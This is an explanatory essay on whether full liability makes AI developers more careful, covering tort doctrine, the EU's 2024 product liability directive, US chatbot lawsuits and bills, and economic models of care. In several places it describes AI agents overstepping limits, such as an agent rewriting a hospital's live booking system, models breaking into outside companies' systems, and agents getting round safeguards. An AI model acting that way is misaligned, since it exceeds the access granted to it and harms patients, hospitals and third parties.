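# Does making AI developers fully responsible for harm make them more or less careful?

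## What does it mean to make AI developers fully responsible?

AI liability is the law on who pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Several companies are usually involved between the training of a model and the harm it causes, and lawyers still dispute how to divide the cost among them. One proposal would make the developer, the company that builds and trains the model, pay the whole cost. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants AI companies to pay for any harm they cause, even if they followed best practice. Supporters expect such a rule to make developers more careful. Whether it would depends a good deal on what "fully responsible" means, and people use the phrase for quite different rules.

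### What a liability claim is for

Most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs, such as careless injury, that people can commit against each other without having a contract. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the injured person starts the case and the state need not take part. That person has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial. The usual remedy is money, called damages, and the great majority of claims settle before trial.

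Liability claims can serve compensation, deterrence or justice. Compensation means that the victim does not bear the loss alone. Deterrence means that people have a reason to prevent harm because they may have to pay for it. Justice here means that someone who wrongs another person owes repair to that person in particular, whether or not the payment changes anyone's future conduct.

These aims can be pursued separately. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that compensation could not be the point of tort law, because courts are such an expensive way to deliver it. New Zealand later replaced negligence suits over personal injury with public insurance. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, discusses a similar option for AI agents: a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly without determining who was to blame. Since a fund could pay victims, the case for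 charging developers has to rest on deterrence or justice. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks that justice between the two parties is at the core of tort doctrine, but mostly sets it aside for advanced AI. Preventing something like a biological catastrophe plausibly matters more than fairness between two litigants. Whether liability makes developers more careful is also a question about deterrence.

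### One outage, four parties

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to maintain its software. One night the agent edits the booking software and takes the whole system down for two days. The developer trained the model inside the agent. The deployer is a software firm that turned the model into a maintenance tool and sells it to hospitals. The hospital is the user: its staff gave the agent its task and its permissions. A patient whose urgent scan vanishes from the calendar, and whose illness gets worse in the meantime, is a bystander who never chose the system and has no contract with the company that built the model. (One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own agent directly.)

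The rule the court applies determines what the patient can recover from the developer. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that the developer was careless, for example by never testing how the model behaves with access to a live database, and that such a test would have prevented the outage. Proving that the test would have prevented it can be hard when nobody can read the model's inner workings, although Ramakrishnan points out that courts have often relaxed the proof required when the carelessness is plain.

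Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If courts added releasing AI agents to the list, the patient would need to prove only that the agent caused the outage and that the outage caused the injury.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mix of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, despite its reputation for being strict. The patient would argue that an agent able to rewrite a live booking system without asking anyone first has a defective design. The doctrine covers only products that somebody sells or distributes,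 so it would not help the patient if the agent had been an in-house experiment that escaped from the developer's computers.

Vicarious liability means being legally responsible for someone else's wrong, as an employer is when an employee injures someone in the course of the job. Some scholars would treat an AI agent like the employee. If a human technician would have been careless to make the same edit, whoever the agent was working for would pay, which could be either the hospital or the developer.

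Contributory fault, the injured party's own carelessness, can also reduce or bar a claim. Perhaps the hospital let the agent change the live system and kept no backup. The patient did nothing careless, so only the hospital's own claim is at risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a sceptical newsletter history of liability, recounts that under older American law, a plaintiff who had contributed to the harm in any way could lose the case entirely.

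The hospital's second problem is that much of its loss is purely financial, such as cancelled appointments, overtime and lost income. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing this kind of loss only in narrow circumstances. The hospital might have to rely on whatever its contract with the deployer promises, while the patient with a bodily injury has the more ordinary tort claim.

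### The three parts of "full"

Calls for full responsibility combine three separate demands. The developer should pay even if no one proves it was at fault, pay for the whole loss even where others contributed, and pay with no cap on the amount.

To see how much each part changes, suppose the outage causes $10 million of harm to patients, and a court attributes 50% of it to the developer, 20% to the deployer and 30% to the hospital.

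| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each party pays its share | $0 | $5 million |
| Liability without fault, each party pays its share | $5 million | $5 million |
| Liability without fault, for the whole loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| The same, with a $4 million cap | $4 million | $4 million |

In the lower three rows, the careful developer and the careless one pay the same amount once the outage has happened. Under those rules, care saves the developer money only by making an outage less likely or less severe. Under negligence, care is also a defence.

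A developer that pays for the whole loss may or may not be able to recover part of it from others. Under "joint and several liability", the victim can collect everything from any one of the responsible parties, and the party that pays can often then pursue the others for their shares. If the developer can recover $3 million from the hospital, the hospital still bears the cost of its missing backup. In the strongest form of full developer liability, the developer cannot recover that money, so it pays for the hospital's carelessness as well as its own.

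Actual proposals tend to have one or two of the parts. A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, has the first but not the second. Weil, who helped design the bill, explains in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the developer would pay without fault when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In the hospital case, that condition might defeat the patient's claim, since a hospital that gives an agent unrestricted access to a live system could perhaps foresee trouble.

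Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) after an OpenAI model under test broke into outside companies' systems. The proposal combines the first two parts, but it might make the model's user jointly and severally liable with the company hosting the model. If the hospital counts as the user, the patient could collect the entire $10 million from the hospital, which is not what people usually mean when they say AI developers should answer for their products.

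Nuclear power is an example of liability without the third part. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators are liable for radioactive releases, but only up to a limit. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if you see liability chiefly as a way to compensate victims. A cap weakens deterrence, because harm beyond it costs the company nothing. Even without a legal cap, though, no company can pay out more than it has.

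Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a much narrower position in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers. According to Weil, a developer would share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. The developer would still have to be at fault, and it could be liable for only part of the loss.

None of the three parts determines which kinds of loss a developer must pay for. Porcaro concedes that strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for courts, also covers only physical harm. A rule could therefore be strict, undivided and uncapped and still leave the hospital uncompensated for its cancelled appointments.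 In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) doubt that one rule could suit every case, and would match different rules to different uses of AI and kinds of harm.

### What a careful developer does

Economists of law distinguish the care level, which is how much precaution goes into an activity, from the activity level, which is how much of the activity takes place. Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The driver's care level may be high, but the detour exposes more pedestrians to the truck. Few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident along the way, so they would have a reason to weigh the view against the risk.

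For the developer of the hospital's model, care includes testing it on a mock booking system before release and adding safeguards, such as a block on changes to live records until a person approves them. It also includes monitoring after release to catch agents that get round the block. The activity level covers how many models the developer builds, how widely it offers them and whether it releases a given model at all. In practice the two overlap, because the same step can be both a precaution and a decision about how much to release. Anthropic held back a model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and two months later released another with safeguards that passed some queries to a weaker model. OpenAI opened some of its riskier cybersecurity functions to users who had verified their identity.

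The distinction matters because people disagree about how much negligence law covers. Weil observes that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver really needed an SUV. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, so a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm caused by its decision to release the system, even if it had run those tests.

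Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be a failure of care. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

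The drug case is good authority for extreme cases, where nobody should have released the product. It helps less with a model like the hospital's, which might serve a thousand hospitals well and cripple one. To call that release negligent, a court would have to weigh the whole product's benefits against its dangers, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence to decide them. Weil's worry looks fairly strong for these intermediate cases.

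### Liability and blame

In ordinary speech, holding someone responsible means blaming them, but legal liability is a duty to pay, and it can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy. Holmes emphasized a case about a farmer whose hayrick was at risk of catching fire by itself. The farmer tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable, because the test was what a reasonable person would have done. Holmes wrote that a naturally clumsy man's defects would be allowed for "in the courts of heaven", but that his slips were no less troublesome to his neighbours. Strict liability goes further, since someone who blasts with explosives must pay for the damage even if they acted reasonably.

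Someone can also deserve blame without owing damages. If the developer's managers knew that the agent tended to rewrite live systems and shipped it anyway, they would deserve blame even if no hospital ever lost a booking. But without an injury, nobody could sue for damages.

Under a rule of full liability, a developer could be held liable without a finding that it had behaved badly. This may make the rule a slightly weaker deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that litigation deters companies more through damage to their reputation than through the money they lose, and plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault have less reason to look for embarrassing evidence. But plaintiffs seeking punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, would still look for it.

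### Who takes care when the developer pays

The case for full responsibility starts from the intuition that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Developers also know their own models better than any regulator does. American judges and scholars made nearly the same argument about manufacturers in the mid-twentieth century, when they expanded strict liability for products and expected a "race to the top" on safety. Hyperdimensional calls the expansion a failure that raised prices and drove useful products off the market, but acknowledges that nobody can say how many lives it saved.

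The opposite intuition is that people take less care when someone else pays for the harm, which economists call moral hazard. If the developer will cover the whole loss from an outage, including the part that a backup would have prevented, the hospital can save money by not keeping backups. The effect may be small, because a hospital has other reasons to keep its booking system running. But anyone who expects the developer to be more careful because it has to pay should also expect the hospital to be at least somewhat less careful because it doesn't, and either of them could have prevented the outage.

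## How far are AI developers responsible under the law now?

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. Injured people rely mostly on negligence and product liability, and lawyers are still working out how those rules apply to software that acts on its own. From 9 December 2026, the EU will come fairly close to full developer liability for some kinds of harm. American law is further away, although a few bills, like the European rules, would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care.

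### Europe's new product liability rules

In 2024 the EU replaced its 1985 product liability law, which dealt with physical goods and left it unclear whether software was covered. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If another firm builds a model into its own product, the model counts as a component, and an injured person can sue both companies if a defect in the model made the product defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

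Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its model did.

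An outsider can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.

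If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A broader presumption applies in very technical cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

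In the hospital example, the patient could argue that a two-day outage was an obvious malfunction. Showing that it worsened the illness would be harder, but a delayed diagnosis is the kind of harm to expect when a booking system loses a scan.

The directive also extends a manufacturer's liability past the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This matters a great deal for AI, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time. But the manufacturer is not liable for a missing safety update if the customer controls installation and ignores the update.

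Developers still have several defences. A component maker can argue that the fault lay in the design of the larger product, so the developer of the hospital's model might blame the software firm that gave the agent too much freedom. A more important one is the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer can't rely on its own ignorance if others could have found the defect. Finland and Luxembourg refused to allow this defence under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such stricter rules.

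The directive is much stronger on the other two parts of "full" responsibility. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's contribution does not reduce what the victim can collect from them, although the victim's own fault can. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million euros. The new directive has no such option, and companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

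It does not cover every kind of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. The patient could claim for the worsened illness, but the hospital could not claim for its cancelled appointments.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind states and not private parties. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. Older products stay under the old rules,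 but a substantial modification, such as a major update to a model, counts as putting the product on the market again.

### A withdrawn proposal and a German ruling

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had established a company's fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

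The proposal fell some way short of full developer liability because it still required fault. It would mainly have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability law, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. They now depend on the separate fault rules of 27 countries, and on whatever help each country gives them in proving their case.

National courts can also hold AI companies liable under other laws. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The security expert Schneier writes in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, and that it treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. He compares the dispute to the old distinction between a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, and a newspaper,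 which is liable for what it prints.

The ruling is strong on user carelessness, because Google could not avoid liability by blaming people who failed to check its answers. But Google both built the system and published its answers, so the case does not settle who pays when a developer supplies a model to someone else. In a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the deployer paid. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

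### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, people can sue an AI developer for negligence under ordinary state law. A product liability claim may work better, but the claimant first has to persuade the court that an AI system is a product. Families whose children died have brought the best-known test cases so far.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design drew him into a harmful relationship with a chatbot character, and that the company failed to protect children or warn parents. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. As UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, the court accepted that the app could be a product because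 the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. That leaves one trial judge's early ruling, which other courts do not have to follow.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him in his plans and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model behind it. OpenAI denies responsibility, and in its answer of November 2025 it blamed misuse of the product and pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that the chatbot had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help. The law firm Anderson Kill groups the case with Garcia's and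 a Colorado one, *Peralta*, as tests of whether strict product liability applies to chatbots.

Current law is far from making the developer pay for the whole loss, as OpenAI's answer shows. A user's misuse can reduce or defeat a claim. Under the strongest version of full developer liability, OpenAI would gain nothing by proving that a user broke its terms.

Even if courts clearly ruled that chatbots are products, product liability might not cover activities such as in-house use and the release of open-source models, according to Ramakrishnan. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Jones Walker describes the statute as narrow because it creates no strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

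The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer without a human telling it to. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is slightly too broad if it covers negligence, because a victim could still sue a careless developer, but it is right about a developer that took reasonable care. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to make companies answer for what their systems do.

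### The American bills

Several bills followed reports in 2026 that AI models had broken into outside systems, and lawmakers proposed others in response to the chatbot deaths. The bills differ most in what a claimant would have to prove.

| Bill | When the developer would be liable | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
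| New Jersey A5607 | A chatbot injures a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care | In its second Assembly committee, November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | It failed to take reasonable care; the bill also allows strict liability claims | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Its agent hacks a system after reckless design or a lack of reasonable limits | Introduced autumn 2026 |
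| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (US Senate) | It breached a duty to design against catastrophic risks | In negotiation, September 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act (US Senate) | It breached a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Vermont H.792 | It failed to take reasonable care | Introduced 2026 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Shielded when professionals use its AI, unless it was reckless or worse | Introduced June 2025 |

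Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) comes closest of the federal bills to full developer liability. Stanciuc reports that developers could not use reasonable care as a defence. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which might help someone like the hospital's patient. But Trahan has released it only as a discussion draft, and it is still far from becoming law.

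New Jersey's A5607 has got further. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it passed its first committee in October by five votes to one, with one abstention. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". This would not seem to protect the hospital's patient, who never used the system. The bill also covers businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available, so a shop that puts a chatbot on its website could be strictly liable for a model it didn't develop and can't repair.

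The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. Accounts of the standard for liability differ. Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds like negligence. When Hawley announced the plan, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as liability for reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that you know about, and it is harder to prove than negligence. On either account, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable.

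Hawley also backs the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, and National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) also lists strict liability among the available claims. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission. Otherwise, they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, so more of the cost would fall on the developer.

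State bills vary just as widely. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), under the heading "limited liability", would make the developer pay "only if" the plaintiff proves a lack of reasonable care. Rhode Island's SB 358 would drop the need for fault in some cases.

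### Arguments for and against the bills

Supporters mostly argue from deterrence. Durbin said the AI LEAD Act would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to a release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Hawley's examples of harm from reckless design included an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room. Senators at the same hearing argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. These arguments could support either strict liability or a negligence rule, since both reward precautions.

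The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues for strict liability. It says that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care, and compares their work to blasting and handling toxic chemicals, which carry a high risk even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held in the developer's labs, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

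The comparison with blasting is the best of these arguments for strict liability, because it applies even to a careful developer. The other problems have narrower remedies. The European directive addresses hidden evidence through disclosure rules and presumptions, but still requires a defect. A legislature could restrict the contracts. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a second, less sweeping model bill, which would declare that the most advanced AI models are products under state law.

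Critics of the bills worry about cost and competition. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. New Louisiana's *HB190*, an attack on a Louisiana software bill, argues that a vague standard of "reasonable care" invites weak lawsuits that are expensive to defend even when they fail, and that insurance would cost more. This is partly an objection to negligence, because strict liability would remove the argument over reasonable care. The parties could still spend years arguing about whether the AI caused the harm. Roll Call reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the Senate hearing stressed the need to keep up with China.

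Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about their systems. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill, professionals need this information to judge the tools they use. Lummis's office said that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", NBC News reported. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill excludes self-driving cars. But a developer that was only careless could still avoid liability, leaving the professional or the patient with the loss.

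The Trump administration talks about developer responsibility but has not backed a new liability rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". According to Stanciuc, Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules. But existing law does not make creators liable for everything they build. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to deal with AI, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

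Congress could also weaken the state bills through preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Depending on how courts read that phrase, the ban might cover a special liability rule for developers but not ordinary negligence law.

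The Trump America AI Act would leave more power to the states. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would override certain state AI rules but let states give people greater protection than federal law does.

### How close current law comes

In the hospital outage described earlier, the developer was responsible for half of the $10 million of harm to patients. In an EU country that has adopted the new rules, patients who proved that the model was defective could collect all $10 million from the developer. The hospital's failure to keep a backup would not reduce their claim, although the developer could try to recover some of the money from the hospital and the deployer afterwards.

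In the United States, a developer that took reasonable care would usually owe nothing under negligence law. A careless developer might owe only $5 million, since many states have cut back joint and several liability. The patients could sue under product liability law instead, but they would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product.

The European rules differ from full developer liability, at least for injuries, mainly because they require a defect. An agent that serves a thousand hospitals well and cripples one has caused harm, but a court could still decide that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The developer would then owe the patients nothing under the directive, but the whole $10 million under full developer liability.

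## When should liability make a developer more careful, in theory?

In the standard economic model of liability, a developer that used to pay nothing for the harm it caused will usually take more care once it has to pay. But strict liability leads to the same precautions as negligence if courts set the standard of care correctly. The case for strict liability therefore rests on the kinds of care that courts judge badly and the decisions they tend not to judge at all. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits the model's main results to a 1973 paper by Brown.

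### When only the developer can prevent harm

Suppose that only the developer can prevent an AI agent from causing an outage. Let x be the amount it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an outage at that level of spending, and H the harm that an outage does. Spending more lowers the chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The expected cost to everyone is

x + p(x)H

The best level of care minimizes the cost of precautions plus the average cost of the accidents that still happen. More care could make accidents rarer, but at some point another dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of harm.

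Suppose an outage would do $100,000 of harm and has a 20% chance of happening if the developer does nothing. The expected cost is then $20,000. Basic testing costs $6,000 and cuts the chance to 10%, which lowers the total expected cost to $16,000. Exhaustive testing costs $14,000 and cuts the chance to 6%, which brings the total back up to $20,000, so basic testing is the best choice.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for testing and for all the harm, so its own cost equals the total cost and it chooses basic testing, which minimizes that total. Under negligence, suppose the court correctly treats basic testing as reasonable care. A developer that does basic testing pays 6 and owes nothing for any outage. Skipping testing would cost it an expected 20, and exhaustive testing would cost it 14 without adding legal protection, so it again chooses basic testing.

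The developer takes the same care under both rules, but pays 16 under strict liability and 6 under negligence. The difference of 10 is harm that the victims bear under negligence, because a careful developer isn't liable for it.

Under strict liability, courts only have to measure the harm, but under negligence they also have to work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the developer took. If a court mistakenly demanded exhaustive testing, the developer would comply, because exhaustive testing would cost it 14, while basic testing plus expected liability would cost it 16. Negligence would then make the developer more careful than strict liability does, but the extra care would be wasted. If the court demanded too little care, the developer would take only as much as the court demanded.

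Courts can't include some precautions in the legal standard because they can't observe or evaluate them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For AI, the most important such precaution may be safety research. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence would only require developers to adopt well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability would also reward them for finding new ones.

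Suppose an outage would do 100 in harm, and research costing 3 would lead to a test that cuts the chance of an outage from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the developer would spend 3 on the research to save 5 in expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that already does basic testing would save nothing by doing the research, unless a court would call it careless for not doing it. This incentive to do research seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect more care from strict liability. It matters more for AI than for older technologies because, as Weil says, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Developers may still do too little research if their rivals can use the results for free, so Weil would add prizes and public funding.

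### When the user can prevent harm too

Now suppose the hospital that uses the agent can also reduce the risk by having someone review the agent's changes before they take effect. The loss of 100 falls on the hospital, and the law lets the hospital recover it. Developer care still costs 6, and the hospital's review costs 4.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an outage | Expected harm | Total cost | Rule that leads to this result |
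|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 | None of those below |
| Developer only | 6 | 10% | 10 | 16 | Full developer liability |
| Hospital only | 4 | 12% | 12 | 16 | No developer liability |
| Both | 10 | 3% | 3 | 13 | Strict liability with a contributory-fault defence, or negligence |

Under full developer liability, the hospital recovers all its losses whether or not it checks, so it doesn't spend the 4 on checking. The developer expects to pay 20 if it does nothing and 16 if it takes care, so it takes care. Without any developer liability, the developer does nothing, and the hospital spends 4 on the check to cut its expected loss from 20 to 12. The total expected cost is 16 either way. Full liability makes the developer more careful and the hospital less careful, and the chance of an outage is only slightly lower than it would be without liability.

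With a contributory-fault defence, the developer still pays for harm without proof of fault, but only if the hospital did its check. A hospital that skips the check bears an expected loss of 10, so it prefers to spend 4 on checking. Expecting this, the developer also takes care, because spending 6 on care and paying an expected 3 for the remaining harm costs less than the 12 it would expect to pay without care. The total expected cost falls to 13.

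Ordinary negligence also gives 13. The developer avoids liability by taking care, so the hospital bears its own losses and has a reason to check.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) concludes that strict liability without a contributory negligence defence is never the best rule when victims can also take care. This is a serious problem for the strongest form of full developer liability, at least when the user is the person harmed.

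A more careful developer isn't always a good sign. Suppose its care costs 9.5 instead of 6. The cheapest arrangement is now for the hospital to check and the developer to do nothing, for a total cost of 16. Under full liability, though, the hospital has no reason to check. The developer expects this and takes care to make up for it, which brings the total to 19.5.

These results depend on some strong assumptions.

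One assumption is that compensation is complete. In practice, a hospital with a broken booking system also loses staff time and its patients' trust, and it may never recover those losses. That gives it a reason to check the system even when the developer is fully liable. But if the developer is careful, checking lowers the chance of an outage by only seven percentage points, so a check that costs 4 is worthwhile only if the hospital expects an outage to leave it with more than about 57 in uncompensated losses.

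The example also assumes that an outage doesn't hurt the developer's reputation. If hospitals could tell which agents were safer, a hospital that does its own check would pay up to 9 more for an agent from a careful developer, since its expected loss would fall from 12 to 3. The developer's care costs only 6, so it would take care without liability. Shavell shows that sellers lose this incentive when customers know only the average risk. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more if diners can't tell that it is cleaner. Bystanders have even less influence because, as Weil notes, they aren't customers who could switch to another developer.

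Finally, the defence works only if a court can find out whether the hospital made its check. If it can't, the hospital has no reason to check, and the total goes back to 16. Negligence avoids this problem because the hospital bears its losses whether or not the court can see what it did, but it requires the court to judge the developer's care. Which rule works better therefore depends partly on whose care is easier to see. An approval log may be easier for a judge to understand than a developer's testing programme, which would favour strict liability with the defence.

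The defence has less effect when the injured party is a blameless patient. The developer would have to pay in full, and the hospital would have little reason to check unless it had to share the cost or its contract with the developer required checks.

### How much to release

So far the agent has been in one hospital, but the developer also decides how many hospitals to sell it to. Strict liability and negligence lead to different results for that decision, even if courts set the standard of care perfectly.

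As before, basic testing costs 6 per hospital and leaves 10 of expected harm. If all of this harm falls on patients, a careful developer doesn't pay for it under negligence, so it can sell the agent for 6 (ignoring its other costs). A hospital that gets 10 of value from the agent will buy it, even though the testing and expected harm total 16. Under strict liability, the price would be 16 and the hospital wouldn't buy.

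Shavell makes the same point with taxis. If careful drivers aren't liable for the pedestrians they hit, fares will be too low and people will take too many taxis. A court could partly correct for this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which would raise fares. An AI developer held to a similar standard might be more careful with each sale than under strict liability, but still sell too much.

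The result depends on who gets hurt. If the hospital itself suffers the loss and understands the risk, it will count the 10 on top of the price and buy only if the agent is worth at least 16. Negligence then also leads to the right number of sales. The activity-level argument for strict liability therefore applies mainly to harm suffered by bystanders, or by customers who underestimate the danger.

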